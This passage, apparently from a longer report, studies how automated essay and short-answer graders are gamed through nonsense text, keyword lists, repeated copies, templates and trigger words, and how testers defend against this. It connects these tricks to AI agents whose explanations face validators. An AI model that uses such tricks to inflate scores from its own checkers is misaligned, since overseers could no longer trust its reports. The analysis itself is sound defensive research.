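Cahill and colleagues also wanted a method that would work on nonsense from other sources. They started by observing that BABEL's words have little to do with one another. Rare words don't cause the nonsense, since a BABEL sentence reworded in plainer language, "Society will always approve lessons; some for murders and others to a grant", makes no more sense than the original.

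Their measure represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, learned from 100 billion words of news text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The program compares every pair of content words in the essay and averages the results:

$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of content words, $v_i$ is the list for word $i$, and the cosine is higher for more closely related words. BABEL's essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096 on all five tasks. Good-faith essays averaged 0.114 to 0.135 on four of the tasks, and the two groups hardly overlapped on those four.

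On task E, the comparison of two sources, good-faith essays averaged only 0.103 and overlapped considerably with BABEL's. This was because the students' essays were less cohesive on this task, not because BABEL's were more cohesive. The paper doesn't explain the students' lower cohesion, but one possibility is that a summary of two sources mixes the subject's technical words with words for who claimed what.

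The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for task E was 0.60, so the best cut-off might catch 80% of the nonsense while also flagging 20% of the real essays, or about 28,000 of the 139,122 in the large collection. Even on task D, where the statistic was 0.98, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of real essays would flag about 1,400, compared with 12 for the random forest. The measure is more general than the detector but too imprecise to use on its own in an exam.

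A language model can detect the same mismatch between words without a special measure. *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, a post on the education blog Curmudgucation, describes an informal trial in which the free version of ChatGPT called one BABEL passage "semantically unstable". But ChatGPT also credited the writer with philosophical ambition, and when asked for a rewrite it produced a readable paragraph about isolationism and war. The blogger didn't ask for a score, so the trial is weak evidence about grading. It does suggest that a model used to judge explanations may add meaning that the text lacks.

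### What the detector leaves open

Perelman replied in 2020 that ETS had solved a problem that didn't exist, because no student could use BABEL in an exam. He had built it to expose what e-rater measures, not to help anyone cheat. He thought e-rater would almost certainly still miss students who used BABEL's methods by padding their essays and memorising long, rare words. He also pointed out that the 2016 version of e-rater still gave a 5 to most of the nonsense essays on some tasks.

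ETS agrees that students are unlikely to write such text, but sees this as a reason to worry less. In high-stakes tests, an essay that gets very different scores from e-rater and a human reader also goes to more human readers. Perelman's essays got their 6s on a practice site, and on the real GRE a human would have read them too. For practice tests with no human reader, Cahill and colleagues propose that e-rater give flagged essays a zero, which would have stopped Perelman's demonstration.

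Perelman seems right about the scores, because although a flag prevents e-rater from reporting a 5 for nonsense, the underlying formula still produces the 5. His prediction about students is less certain, because neither he nor ETS tested essays that were partly nonsense. Cahill and colleagues concede that such essays would be harder to detect but doubt that they would fool e-rater as effectively, and an ETS experiment that replaced 5% of the words supports this doubt.

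If the vocabulary feature is based on the essay's median word by rarity, as its name suggests, an essay that is one-third BABEL-style prose would have a fairly normal value. That would remove the detector's best clue, but also most of the student's credit for rare words. The student would still get credit for length, so Perelman's warning is more convincing about padding than about vocabulary.

Evidence from other scoring programs also supports Perelman on padding. Kabra and colleagues altered real answers by up to 25%, for instance by adding song lyrics, repeating sentences or deleting some. EASE, one of the five programs they tested, scored 82% of the altered answers higher than the originals, though the most robust program did so for only 7%. Most people who graded a selection of the altered answers marked them down.

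The same study gives reason to doubt that developers can fix such weaknesses one at a time. The makers of the BERT-based scorer had trained it to resist shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays, yet it gave BABEL essays higher scores than the other four scorers did. When Kabra and colleagues trained scorers on their own altered essays, the scorers improved only marginally.

ETS's argument that nobody would write like BABEL depends on students being in an exam room with only their memory to work with. ETS similarly regards AI-written essays as a problem mainly for unsupervised writing. Unlike the student, an agent explaining its work is itself a text generator, and it can try again whenever a validator rejects what it wrote.

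## Keyword matching in short-answer grading

A short-answer question asks for a fact or a brief explanation, and the grader judges whether the answer is right, regardless of how well it is written. In that respect, short answers resemble an agent's explanation of its work more than essays do. The simplest way for a computer to grade a short answer is to look for words that a right answer would probably contain.

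### The Edgenuity rule

In September 2020, Monica Chin of The Verge reported that Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, had scored 50 out of 100 on his first assignment in seventh-grade history. The course ran on Edgenuity, an online platform that supplied the lessons and graded the work. According to Chin's report, which Low (2020) reposted in *Covid-Strapped Schools Are Using AI To Grade*, Lazare told his mother, Dana Simmons, that the grade had arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers. Simmons, a history professor, realised that no teacher could have read them. She watched him do more assignments, looked at the correct answers Edgenuity displayed at the end, and guessed that the program was scanning for particular words.

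The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes her method: "Two full sentences, followed by a word salad of all possibly applicable keywords." Lazare began getting 100 on every assignment. Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020) reprints one of his answers, about how Constantinople's location helped it grow rich. It has two sentences on seas and trade routes, followed by the words "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa".

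Edgenuity's website described the scoring much as Simmons had guessed. On some questions, an answer with none of the keywords got 0% and an answer with at least one got 100%. On others, the score depended on how many keywords the answer included. Neither rule, as the company described it, subtracts anything for irrelevant words, so a student who doesn't know the keywords does best by guessing a lot of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each plausible word independently has a 20% chance of being a keyword. Under the first rule, one word then earns full marks 20% of the time, seven words 79% of the time (1 − 0.8⁷), and fourteen words 96% of the time.

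The Constantinople answer is weak evidence that the list mattered. Its two sentences mention trade twice and traders once, and many teachers would have accepted them without the list. None of the reports describes anyone submitting the same answer with and without the extra words. Two students at other schools provided better evidence by often copying the question into the answer box, assuming it would contain some of the keywords. These answers added no information to the question, yet one of the students got full credit "pretty much every time".

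More than 20,000 schools and 20 of the 25 largest American school districts used Edgenuity. These figures don't show how many students gamed it, and Chin had spoken to only eight students. A developer familiar with the platform estimated that short answers made up less than 5% of the course content.

Teachers could override the grades, and the company said its algorithm was only meant to give them "scoring guidance". But most of the students Chin interviewed had never seen a teacher change a grade. Human review is a weak safeguard if the program's score counts unless the reviewer changes it.

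Keyword rules can also fail students who answer in good faith. The Meridian Star's *More students in virtual classrooms without teachers during pandemic* (2021) quotes a Nevada high schooler who estimated that she had received 30 to 40 automatic zeros in one school year and blamed the keywords. Nobody seems to have checked her answers, but her explanation is plausible, since a student can answer correctly in words the question's author didn't think of. If this happens often, even students who know the answer have a reason to add a list of likely keywords.

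Later changes did little to fix these problems. In 2022 the company added a plagiarism checker and Speed Radar, which detects students using a browser extension to fast-forward through lessons (Kuykendall, 2022, *Plagiarism Checker, Speed Radar Features Added to Imagine Learning Edgenuity Platform*). Both tools dealt with students' conduct and left the scoring rule unchanged. In a thread on a consumer review site, *How does it automatically grade the short answer questions?* (greta s., 2019), one user still complained about missed keywords in November 2022, though another had written two years earlier that newer editions also looked at length. These are only anonymous comments, but they suggest that keyword scoring continued after the publicity.

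In July 2024 Imagine Learning (2024), Edgenuity's parent company, announced an AI grading assistant for EdgeEX, the platform's successor. It suggests comments on a student's writing, on points such as clarity and fit with the lesson's objective, which the teacher can use, edit or ignore. This is a better way to divide the work, at least in principle, because a teacher has to act before the student sees the result. The announcement doesn't mention keyword scoring, so it leaves open whether EdgeEX still uses it.

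Shortly after the Edgenuity story, Scott (2020) asked Andreas Oranje, an ETS vice president, what use a grader was if students could game it so easily (*Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets*). Oranje replied that such a grader was "obviously not a very good system" and needed revisiting, but that the answer also depended on the stakes. More error is acceptable in a practice exercise than in an admissions test, but Lazare's 50 out of 100 was a real grade.

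Some platforms tell the writer the rule. Edovo's *How do questions get scored in a course?* describes checks for a minimum number of characters, real words and originality, with a check for relevance only where a facility has turned on machine-learning scoring. A learner whose answer is too short gets a message to write at least 50 characters, and has up to three attempts. The message helps learners who gave a lazy answer and could give a better one, but learners with nothing to say also find out from it how much to write.

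### Measuring how easily a scorer is fooled

To find out what a list of keywords is worth, someone has to score the same answer with and without it. Derrick Higgins and Michael Heilman, then both at ETS, published a general version of this test in 2014. The ETS patent by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, sets out the steps:

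1. Take a set of real answers to a question and have the program score them.
2. Apply one gaming strategy to every answer, for instance by adding 15 words from the question.
3. Have the program score the altered answers.
4. Subtract each answer's first score from its second, and average the differences.

In symbols, the average gain, which the patent calls score lift, is

$$\text{lift}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\text{Score}(s(R_i)) - \text{Score}(R_i)\bigr]$$

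where $R_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ real answers and $s(R_i)$ is the same answer after the alteration. If four answers score 0, 1, 1 and 2 before the alteration and 1, 2, 1 and 2 after it, the lift is half a point.

The test avoids the work of collecting new human grades. The strategies add nothing that deserves credit, so the researchers can treat any average gain in score as undeserved. ETS used the same design when it replaced 5% of the words in GRE essays with rarer synonyms, and the patent lists synonym replacement among its possible alterations.

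The average lift can hide who benefits. In the example above, the answer that already had a 2 couldn't gain anything if 2 was the top score. Students with weak answers are the most likely to cheat, and their average gain may be well above the lift for the whole group. Reporting the lift separately for each starting score would show this difference.

The patent gives results for three scorers, labelled JZ, LT and XC, on ten questions. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, describe the systems in the 2014 article as publicly available ones from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a competition in grading short answers. The researchers tried three strategies, alone and in combination:

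| Strategy | Amounts tried |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | 0, 1 or 2 extra times |
| Add words from the question | 0, 15 or 30 |
| Add general academic words | 0, 5, 15, 20, 25 or 30 |

That makes 53 combinations besides the unaltered answer. For each question and scorer, the researchers reported the combination with the largest lift. JZ was by far the most vulnerable scorer. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised its scores by more than a point on average. If the patent's question numbers match the competition's, all four had a maximum score of 2, so the average gain was more than half the scale.

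Repetition seems to have contributed little to this. Repeating an answer two extra times raised JZ's scores by only 0.18 points on average, and the other two scorers were even less susceptible. In essay scoring, by contrast, copied paragraphs were among the most effective tricks. Adding words from the question worked on all three scorers, and best on JZ. These results make sense if a content scorer mostly checks for particular facts, since a second copy of an answer adds no new words while the question adds several relevant ones. They also fit the experience of the students who pasted Edgenuity's questions into its answer boxes.

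The patent proposes using the results to fix a scorer, for example by flagging answers more than four standard deviations longer than average. That check would catch only crude padding, and an answer with fifteen added words would usually pass.

### Gibberish and shuffled words

Higgins and Heilman altered real answers, so each version still contained something a student had written in good faith. Ding and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, tested whether a scorer would give credit to text with no answer in it. They used the ten questions from the same competition, each scored from 0 to 2 or 0 to 3, and generated 1,000 fake answers with each of 25 methods. The fakes included random letters, random dictionary words, strings of nouns on the topic, correct answers with the words shuffled, and fluent text from the language model GPT-2.

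They tested two typical scorers. The simpler one was a standard statistical classifier whose inputs were answer length, short sequences of words, and fragments of two to five characters. The other was a neural network. A fake counted as rejected only if it scored zero, so an accepted fake may have earned just one point.

| | Simpler scorer | Neural scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human scores on real answers (1 is perfect) | .67 | .77 |
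| Share of fakes rejected | about 77% | about 53% |

The scorer that agreed better with humans was also the easier one to fool, though two scorers can't establish a general rule.

Up to 60% of the shuffled answers got some credit. This is perhaps the least alarming result, because a shuffled correct answer still contains the right words, and a generous teacher might also give "bamboo Pandas eat like to" a point. But on its worst question, each scorer accepted more than 90% of the answers made of random letters.

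The string in the paper's title, "nswvtnvakgxpm", got full marks from the simpler scorer on a chemistry question. Ding and colleagues traced this to the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg". Good answers probably contained words such as "constant" and "investigation", which include the first two pairs, and "kg" is itself an important term. The scorer used letter pairs so that it could recognise misspellings such as "bambboo" for "bamboo", but this also led it to accept nonsense.

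Another likely reason is that the training data contained only students' attempts to answer the question. A program trained to tell poor attempts from good ones has not seen text that is not an attempt, so it may give such text any score. It is unlikely to give a zero if few real answers to the question deserve one.

Ding and colleagues then tried several repairs on the simpler scorer. Adding features for grammatical structure raised the rejection rate by less than two percentage points. When they instead removed the character fragments and single words, the scorer rejected all of the fakes of most types, although it still accepted some of those built from word sequences. Removing these features also made it perform worse on real answers, presumably those with many spelling mistakes in particular.

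The best compromise was adversarial training, which adds fake answers, scored zero, to the training set. Training on shuffled answers made the scorer reject most fakes, with the smallest loss of accuracy on real answers. It also improved the average rejection rate across all types of fake, including types not in the training set.

Filters that screened answers before scoring were harder to tune. One, based on the share of words missing from a dictionary, worked well against the fakes but also blocked about 3.6% of real answers. Another, based on a model of word frequencies in the training answers, blocked more than half of the real answers because any word absent from the training set triggered it.

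### Training against some tricks and testing on others

Students can cheat with tricks that the developers never thought of, so the most informative test of a defence leaves some tricks out of training. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on ACTA, a program that grades short answers in medical exams. ACTA finds the human-marked answer most similar to each new answer and copies its mark if the two are similar enough. On real answers, it is nearly as accurate as a human grader.

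A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis. The researchers simulated three things a student who didn't know the answer might do: copy words from the description, summarise it, or list several diagnoses including the right one. The exam's guidelines count such a list as wrong. The table shows how often each defence accepted a fake answer as correct.

| Trick | No defence | Trained on all three tricks | Trained on the other two | Other two, majority vote | Other two, ridge regression | GPT-4 |
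|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 11% |
| Summary | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Mixed list | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 1% |

Mixed lists were the most effective trick against the undefended program. They closely resemble Lazare's keyword list, since both offer many candidates and rely on the grader to find the right one. In an earlier experiment that the paper summarises, Baldwin and colleagues found that listing several answers succeeded 57% of the time.

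Training on all three tricks cut the success rate of each to about 4% or less. The fourth column is a better test of the defence, because the program had seen no examples of the trick being used. The defence still worked well against summaries and mixed lists, but it did not help against copied words. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues conclude that training on known tricks helps against unknown ones, and that training on mixed lists "markedly improved" results against the two weaker tricks. However, their figures show slightly worse results for copied words.

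The amount of training data may explain the failure. The researchers had 14,657 fakes made of copied words but only 573 summaries and 584 mixed lists. Holding out the copied words left at most 1,157 fakes to train on, while holding out either of the other tricks left more than 15,000. The success on summaries is weaker evidence, because a summary of the patient's description reuses many of the same words as a copied-word answer. The drop from 43.5% to 6.7% on mixed lists is the strongest evidence that a defence can work against a new trick. But all three tricks came from the same research team, and a trick invented by a real student could differ from them more than they differ from one another.

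The two combined methods added four other language models, pretrained on medical or scientific text, to ACTA. The majority vote used the most common grade among the models. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, learned how much weight to give each model. Ridge regression helped most with copied words, reducing their success rate from 6.7% to 4.0%, and made no real difference to mixed lists. Accuracy on real answers stayed high throughout the training experiments.

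GPT-4 had no special training for the task, including against the three tricks. Given only a question and an answer, it rejected 99 of 100 mixed lists but accepted 11% of the copied-word answers, more than undefended ACTA did. With a sample of 100, the true rate for copied-word answers could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%. GPT-4 also marked 6% of the real wrong answers as correct.

The paper explains that when the copied words gave no clue to the disease, GPT-4 sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and then credited the student with it. GPT-4 could therefore give credit for a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the answer, whereas a keyword rule gives credit for the right word in the wrong place. GPT-4 also accepted an answer that mentioned signs of hemolysis, the breakdown of red blood cells, although the full answer required the enzyme deficiency that had caused it.

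## Memorised templates and the human readers behind the machine

Researchers invented the tricks in the medical-exam study. People taking English tests for a university place or a visa learn theirs from coaching schools and online videos. They memorise a template, an essay with gaps, and fill the gaps with words that suit the question.

Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, reprint a template they found online, with about 225 fixed words and four gaps. One sentence begins "The most preponderant one is that ___ can not only contribute to ___". A test taker could put "homework" and "discipline" in those gaps, or "space travel" and "medicine". Most of the other sentences refer to merits and advantages without naming any.

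*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) reports that the Pearson Test of English (PTE) asks for an essay of 200 to 300 words. The template therefore meets the length requirement before the test taker has written anything about the topic.

Features such as grammar, length and vocabulary can't distinguish a filled template from a real answer. The template's grammar is mostly sound because somebody else worked on it, though this one includes the error "such an essential attributes". It has an introduction, several points and a conclusion. Words such as "colossal" and "efficacy" are uncommon, but much less strange than the vocabulary that exposed BABEL's essays as nonsense. The words in the gaps come from the question, so the essay also appears to be on topic.

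E-rater's general flags wouldn't reliably catch a memorised template either. Perelman says they check for excessive repetition, off-topic text, wording copied from the question, unusual length and odd organisation, all of which a template can avoid. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some flags were more consistent than others at picking out essays that e-rater and human readers would score differently. By 2026, Hao was listing memorised text among the things scoring systems typically check for before they score an essay.

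### The gap in scores from mainland China

ETS researchers found a possible effect of memorised text while checking whether e-rater treated different groups fairly. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) compared e-rater's scores with human scores on about 3,000 essays for each of the GRE's two writing tasks. For most groups the averages were almost the same. But on the Issue task, essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human readers. Perelman, citing the 2012 journal version of the study, gives the difference as 0.60 standard deviations.

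Bridgeman and colleagues suggested that coaching might be responsible. Schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorise long passages of generic, correct English. A human reader might notice that such a passage didn't quite fit the question and mark it down, while e-rater would reward its grammar and structure. The researchers gave two reasons to take this possibility seriously. Essays from Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin, showed a much smaller gap. The mainland gap was also smaller on the Argument task, where they thought memorised text would be harder to use.

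A follow-up study, which Wendler and Bridgeman summarise, found the same 0.45-point gap in 4,005 Issue essays from mainland China. It found almost no gap in 672 Issue essays from Taiwan, which averaged 2.73 from e-rater and 2.76 from human readers.

The follow-up also compared the essays feature by feature, and the results only partly fit the coaching explanation. The mainland essays were longer than average and scored higher on organisation and vocabulary, as would be expected if they contained memorised passages. But they also had more errors of grammar, usage and mechanics, and passages learned from a coaching school should have few. Students may have made these errors in sentences they added themselves, or coaching may matter less than e-rater's tendency to overvalue length. The study also found e-rater too lenient on errors, so the program would overrate a long essay full of mistakes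 whether or not it was memorised.

Perelman suggests that e-rater's weakness at catching article errors may be another cause, since it could help native Mandarin speakers. The Taiwanese results count against this, because the same weakness should have raised those scores too.

*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) gives better evidence of memorised text. *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, quotes the report at length. Expert readers who reviewed essays from China often found generic statements that would suit any topic, especially in Argument essays. This supports the claim that students used memorised text, but it weakens one of the original reasons for blaming it for the score gap, because the gap was smaller on the Argument task. Coaching probably explains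 some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

The readers said they were trained to treat such text neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. Ramineni and Williamson describe them as following conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. This difference matters for templates because a reader can apply a rule such as "no ideas of its own, so no more than a 3", while in a weighted sum good structure and vocabulary can make up for having no ideas.

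### Subtracting the template

Samant and colleagues built a detector for PTE essays at Pearson, so they were evaluating their own company's product. They remove everything the test taker didn't compose and see what is left.

The program holds a list of known templates, cut into shorter pieces because test takers mix parts of several. It checks the essay a few words at a time for near matches with these pieces and with the exam question, since people misremember or change words. It then counts the words that match no template, the words that don't come from the question, and the words that match neither, and also expresses each count as a percentage. If 180 words of a 250-word essay match templates and another 30 come from the question, the test taker contributed 40 words, or 16%. A random forest, the same kind of classifier that ETS used against BABEL, uses these six figures to detect whether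 the essay relies heavily on templates.

Experts had labelled 319 essays, and the researchers kept 106 of them for testing. The detector flagged 32 of the 55 test essays that experts had put in the heaviest category of template use, and none of the other 51. Its precision was 100% and its recall 58%. Some of the essays it missed used templates that weren't on the list.

The detector raised no false alarms in 51 essays, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. Precision also depends on how common templates are, and half the essays in this collection used them. If only one essay in ten relied on a template and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would correctly flag 58 out of 1,000 essays and wrongly flag 9, so about one flag in seven would be wrong. Pearson has people check a sample of flagged essays before it sets the threshold for real exams.

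Hughes and Clesham, also writing about Pearson's own test, report a larger trial. Two human raters and the detector each checked 2,000 essays. The raters agreed on 1,530, and among those the detector flagged 16 that neither rater had flagged. Pearson reviewed the 16, found that all contained a lot of template text, and concluded that the detector had been right about all 16.

That conclusion is too generous. Pearson's raters penalise an essay only if it is largely memorised and the test taker's own writing fails to address the question adequately or show a good-faith attempt. As Hughes and Clesham describe it, the review establishes only that the essays contained memorised text. The trial also leaves out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, which were presumably the hardest to judge. A mistake is serious for the test taker, because since 2022 a response above the threshold has automatically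 scored zero.

People find these judgments difficult too. In a separate set of 4,000 essays that Samant and colleagues describe, two readers agreed 77% of the time on whether an essay used a template, compared with the 59% expected if they had assigned the labels at random in the same proportions. One reason is that raters usually give the writer the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same words in several essays. Perelman recounts a similar case from decades ago at Brooklyn College, where readers of placement essays might not have found a single essay odd, but noticed a whole batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

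The same subtraction could expose stock phrases in agents' explanations. A developer could collect explanations from many unrelated tasks, remove recurring wording and anything copied from the task description, and measure how much is left. "I updated the parser to improve reliability and verified that everything works as expected" might be left with one informative word, "parser". But stock phrases may be harder to match in these explanations than in essays, because a language model can reword a stock sentence every time it uses it, while many test takers write the same memorised sentences.

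### When the templates change

Even people who have to memorise their templates can switch to new ones. After Pearson released its first detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily, while forums and influencers told test takers that "PTE banned templates" and recommended replacements. Pearson added the new templates to its list and developed a way to find others by searching large numbers of real answers for similar passages. Each update raised the share of essays flagged, which then fell again as the advice changed. Samant and colleagues show this in a graph but removed the dates and percentages to protect company information, so outsiders can't tell how quickly a detector becomes less effective.

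Encouragingly, Pearson also reports that online videos increasingly warn test takers that a template alone won't earn a high score. The videos tell them to write about the actual question, put more than single words in the template's gaps and avoid errors in what they add. If test takers follow this advice, the detector has made gaming more like writing an essay. But the evidence is only Pearson's impression of the videos, and it doesn't show that anyone's English improved.

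ETS has tried to make templates less useful by changing the questions. Wendler and Bridgeman describe GRE tasks in which two people see the same argument but get different instructions. One has to examine the argument's unstated assumptions, while the other has to say which questions would need answers before anyone accepted its recommendation. A memorised general critique fits neither task very well.

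ETS tried these tasks on volunteers who had just finished the real exam and collected 17,356 usable essays. E-rater agreed with human readers about as well as it had on the older tasks, which shows that it could score the new essays. The trial doesn't show that the new instructions discouraged memorising, since the volunteers had little to gain from a high score. E-rater used one general formula for all the versions of a task, so human readers would mainly be responsible for noticing that someone had followed the wrong instruction.

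### A reader beside the machine

For the GRE, ETS decided to use e-rater's score only to check the human score, an approach it calls a check score. A person and e-rater score the essay separately. If the two scores are within half a point, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person scores the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores.

This check removes most of the reward for fooling the machine. If e-rater gives a template essay a 5 and a human reader gives it a 3, the essay goes to another reader instead of receiving a 4. Ramineni and Williamson report that the check prevented differences between e-rater and human readers from harming test takers' scores.

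It doesn't remove the reward entirely. In an invented example, a template essay deserves a 3 and e-rater gives it a 4. Each human reader independently has a 20% chance of being fooled by the template and giving it a 4, and otherwise gives it a 3.

| How the final score is made | Average result |
|---|---|
| E-rater alone | 4.00 |
| Average of e-rater and one reader | 3.60 |
| One reader, with e-rater as a check | 3.28 |
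| Average of two readers | 3.20 |

The check is weakest when the reader and e-rater make the same error, which is why it does slightly worse than two readers. If a memorised template leads the first reader to score an essay too high, e-rater's score is also too high, so the two scores agree and nobody else reads the essay.

E-rater shares some weaknesses with human readers, since it learned from readers who favour long, fluent essays. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, an ETS overview (Zhang, 2013), lists among common human errors the halo effect, in which a reader impressed by one quality of an essay rates the whole essay more highly. Zhang also accepts that long memorised passages may influence human readers. But Bejar and colleagues found no sign that stock sentences had raised readers' grades on the GRE, so readers may be less swayed by empty phrases than by length.

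Even with the check, many essays need a second human reader. ETS expected this for 41% of Issue essays and 47% of Argument essays. More than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012, Zhang reports, and each wrote two essays. Two readers per essay would have meant about 2.6 million readings, while the check would have needed about 1.9 million, or 28% fewer. A limit looser than half a point would reduce the number further but let more inflated scores through. ETS chose half a point because at that limit no group of test takers showed a worrying difference in scores.

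The advantage of averaging the human and machine scores is consistency. Wendler and Bridgeman describe a study of 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. The researchers used scores from one sitting to predict the score human readers alone gave in the other.

| Scoring of each essay | Predictions within half a point |
|---|---|
| One reader | 72.9% |
| One reader, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
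| Two readers | 76.6% |
| One reader averaged with e-rater | 77.7% |

For ordinary test takers, averaging the human and machine scores works slightly better than adding a second human reader. But a tactic that only a few people use would hardly affect figures like these, and averaging lets those few keep part of any extra points the machine gives them. According to Zhang, in 2013 ETS was combining the two scores for TOEFL but using e-rater only to check the human score on the GRE.

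### Pearson adds people to its speaking test

Pearson began with machine scoring and added more human judgement later. Hughes and Clesham announced in August 2024 that people would score the content of every answer on two PTE speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture. Test takers had been using templates there too. One consists largely of "I can see" followed by a colour or a number, and some people choose the colours before they have seen the picture. (Pearson adds that the result doesn't score particularly well.)

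The human rater sees a short message from the detector, such as "Some evidence of gaming", and decides on a score. If that score differs at all from the machine's, a senior rater makes the final decision. This process brings together the detector's record of templates from the whole testing population and the rater's ability to judge whether the rest of the answer is a sincere attempt. It also lets Pearson act on doubtful cases without automatically giving every suspicious answer a zero.

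Pearson tested the arrangement on 998 people and found a correlation of 0.95 between speaking scores with and without the human raters. That is reassuring for honest test takers but is little evidence about gaming. If few people in the trial used templates, the correlation would be high even if the raters caught no templates at all. The raters also didn't see the detector's messages, so the trial didn't test the system Pearson was about to launch. Seeing those messages could also make raters less independent, since someone who reads "Significant evidence of gaming" may look less carefully for signs of honest work.

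The change did not extend to essays. The machine continued to score those, with people reading only the ones it found anomalous.

### Australia's decision and the GRE today

Australia planned to fully introduce automated scoring by 2020 for the persuasive and narrative writing in NAPLAN, its national test for pupils in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9. It postponed the plan indefinitely after public criticism. Cahill and colleagues describe the episode as an example of a wider dispute over what these programs measure and whether a machine's score can acceptably replace a person's. They don't say which objection led to the postponement.

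Zhang argued in 2013 that a machine should score high-stakes essays alone only if its developers have broad evidence that the scores are valid, can catch faulty scores before anyone receives them, and make the system's workings reasonably transparent. Transparency can conflict with preventing gaming. Perelman's team used ETS's published list of features to design BABEL, and Pearson now withholds its detection rates.

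The GRE has changed since ETS described its check score. Test takers have written one essay instead of two since September 2023. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) says that essays receive an e-rater score but doesn't explain how that score affects the result. Inspira Advantage (2026), a test-preparation company, says that ETS averages the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree and brings in a second reader when they don't. A test-preparation company is a weak source for ETS's procedures, but if this account is right, a template that raises e-rater's score without causing a disagreement now adds half of that increase to the test taker's result.

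## Essay scoring with language models

A human reader can notice that a memorised essay never addresses the question, but e-rater's features largely miss this. Newer scorers process the text itself instead of a list of measurements, so they might detect the problem too. Many start with a neural network, such as BERT, that has already learned general patterns of language. Developers then train the network on thousands of graded essays until its output matches the grades. More recently, developers have given a large language model the question, the essay and a rubric (the written scoring criteria) and asked it to judge the essay.

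### Neural scorers trained on grades

The early results were discouraging. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) examined three neural scorers on high-school students' answers to eight questions. To find out which words mattered, they used integrated gradients, a method that starts from an empty text, moves towards the real essay in small steps, and adds up how much each word changes the score along the way. These contributions sum to the final score.

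Few words contributed much to the scores. When Singla and colleagues deleted the least important quarter of the words, the BERT-based scorer's agreement with human grades stayed within 5% of its original level. With another scorer, deleting 40% of the words changed the scores by less than 1%. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 2 to 10%, depending on the scorer, and about half of those changes were increases. Adding a false statement to the start of one essay raised its score by one point out of 30 with two scorers and left it unchanged with the third. Two experienced raters agreed that deletions, shuffling and false statements should all have lowered the scores.

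The same scorers gave too much weight to a few specific words. On one question, adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised every score that one scorer gave, by half the scale on average. Finding such words required access to the network's internal calculations, but any student could use them once they were published.

BERT can represent grammar and word order, so the scorers could probably have used them. But training likely did little to reward this, because the words alone predict the grade fairly well in essays written in good faith, and a network can match the grades without learning much else.

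Essay length also predicts grades. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025), both at ETS, trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 15,528 essays by American pupils. Its agreement with human graders was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. They then altered 10,356 other essays and scored them again.

| Alteration | Average change, on a scale from 1 to 6 |
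|---|---|
| Submit two copies of the essay as one | +0.93 |
| Submit three copies as one | +1.28 |
| Add ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 |
| Add three impressive but empty sentences | −0.05 |
| Put the passages in random order | −0.06 |
| Put the words in random order | −2.10 |

Nearly 80% of the essays gained at least a point when a second copy of the text was added. Essays that human graders had given a 3 gained 1.49 points on average from two extra copies. Copying paragraphs was among the best ways to fool e-rater in 2001, and it still worked on a far more sophisticated program 24 years later.

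Rare words and empty sentences didn't help, which is some progress. But three sentences hardly lengthen an essay, so the effect of a whole page of filler is unknown. Ravindran and Choi point out that a developer can easily detect exact copies. That would stop this trick without changing how much the scorer rewards length.

Language models that grade from instructions behave differently, though not always better. Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, wrote fake essays for Brazil's national exam, which awards up to 1,000 points. One consisted of a generic conclusion, full of adverbs and adjectives, repeated over and over. It got 800 points from a BERT-based scorer and 560 from a scorer based on Phi-3, a small language model that the researchers had trained on graded essays. Google's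 Gemini, which they had only asked to apply the exam's criteria, resisted repetition but gave 640 points to a short list of adjectives. (The version was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old.)

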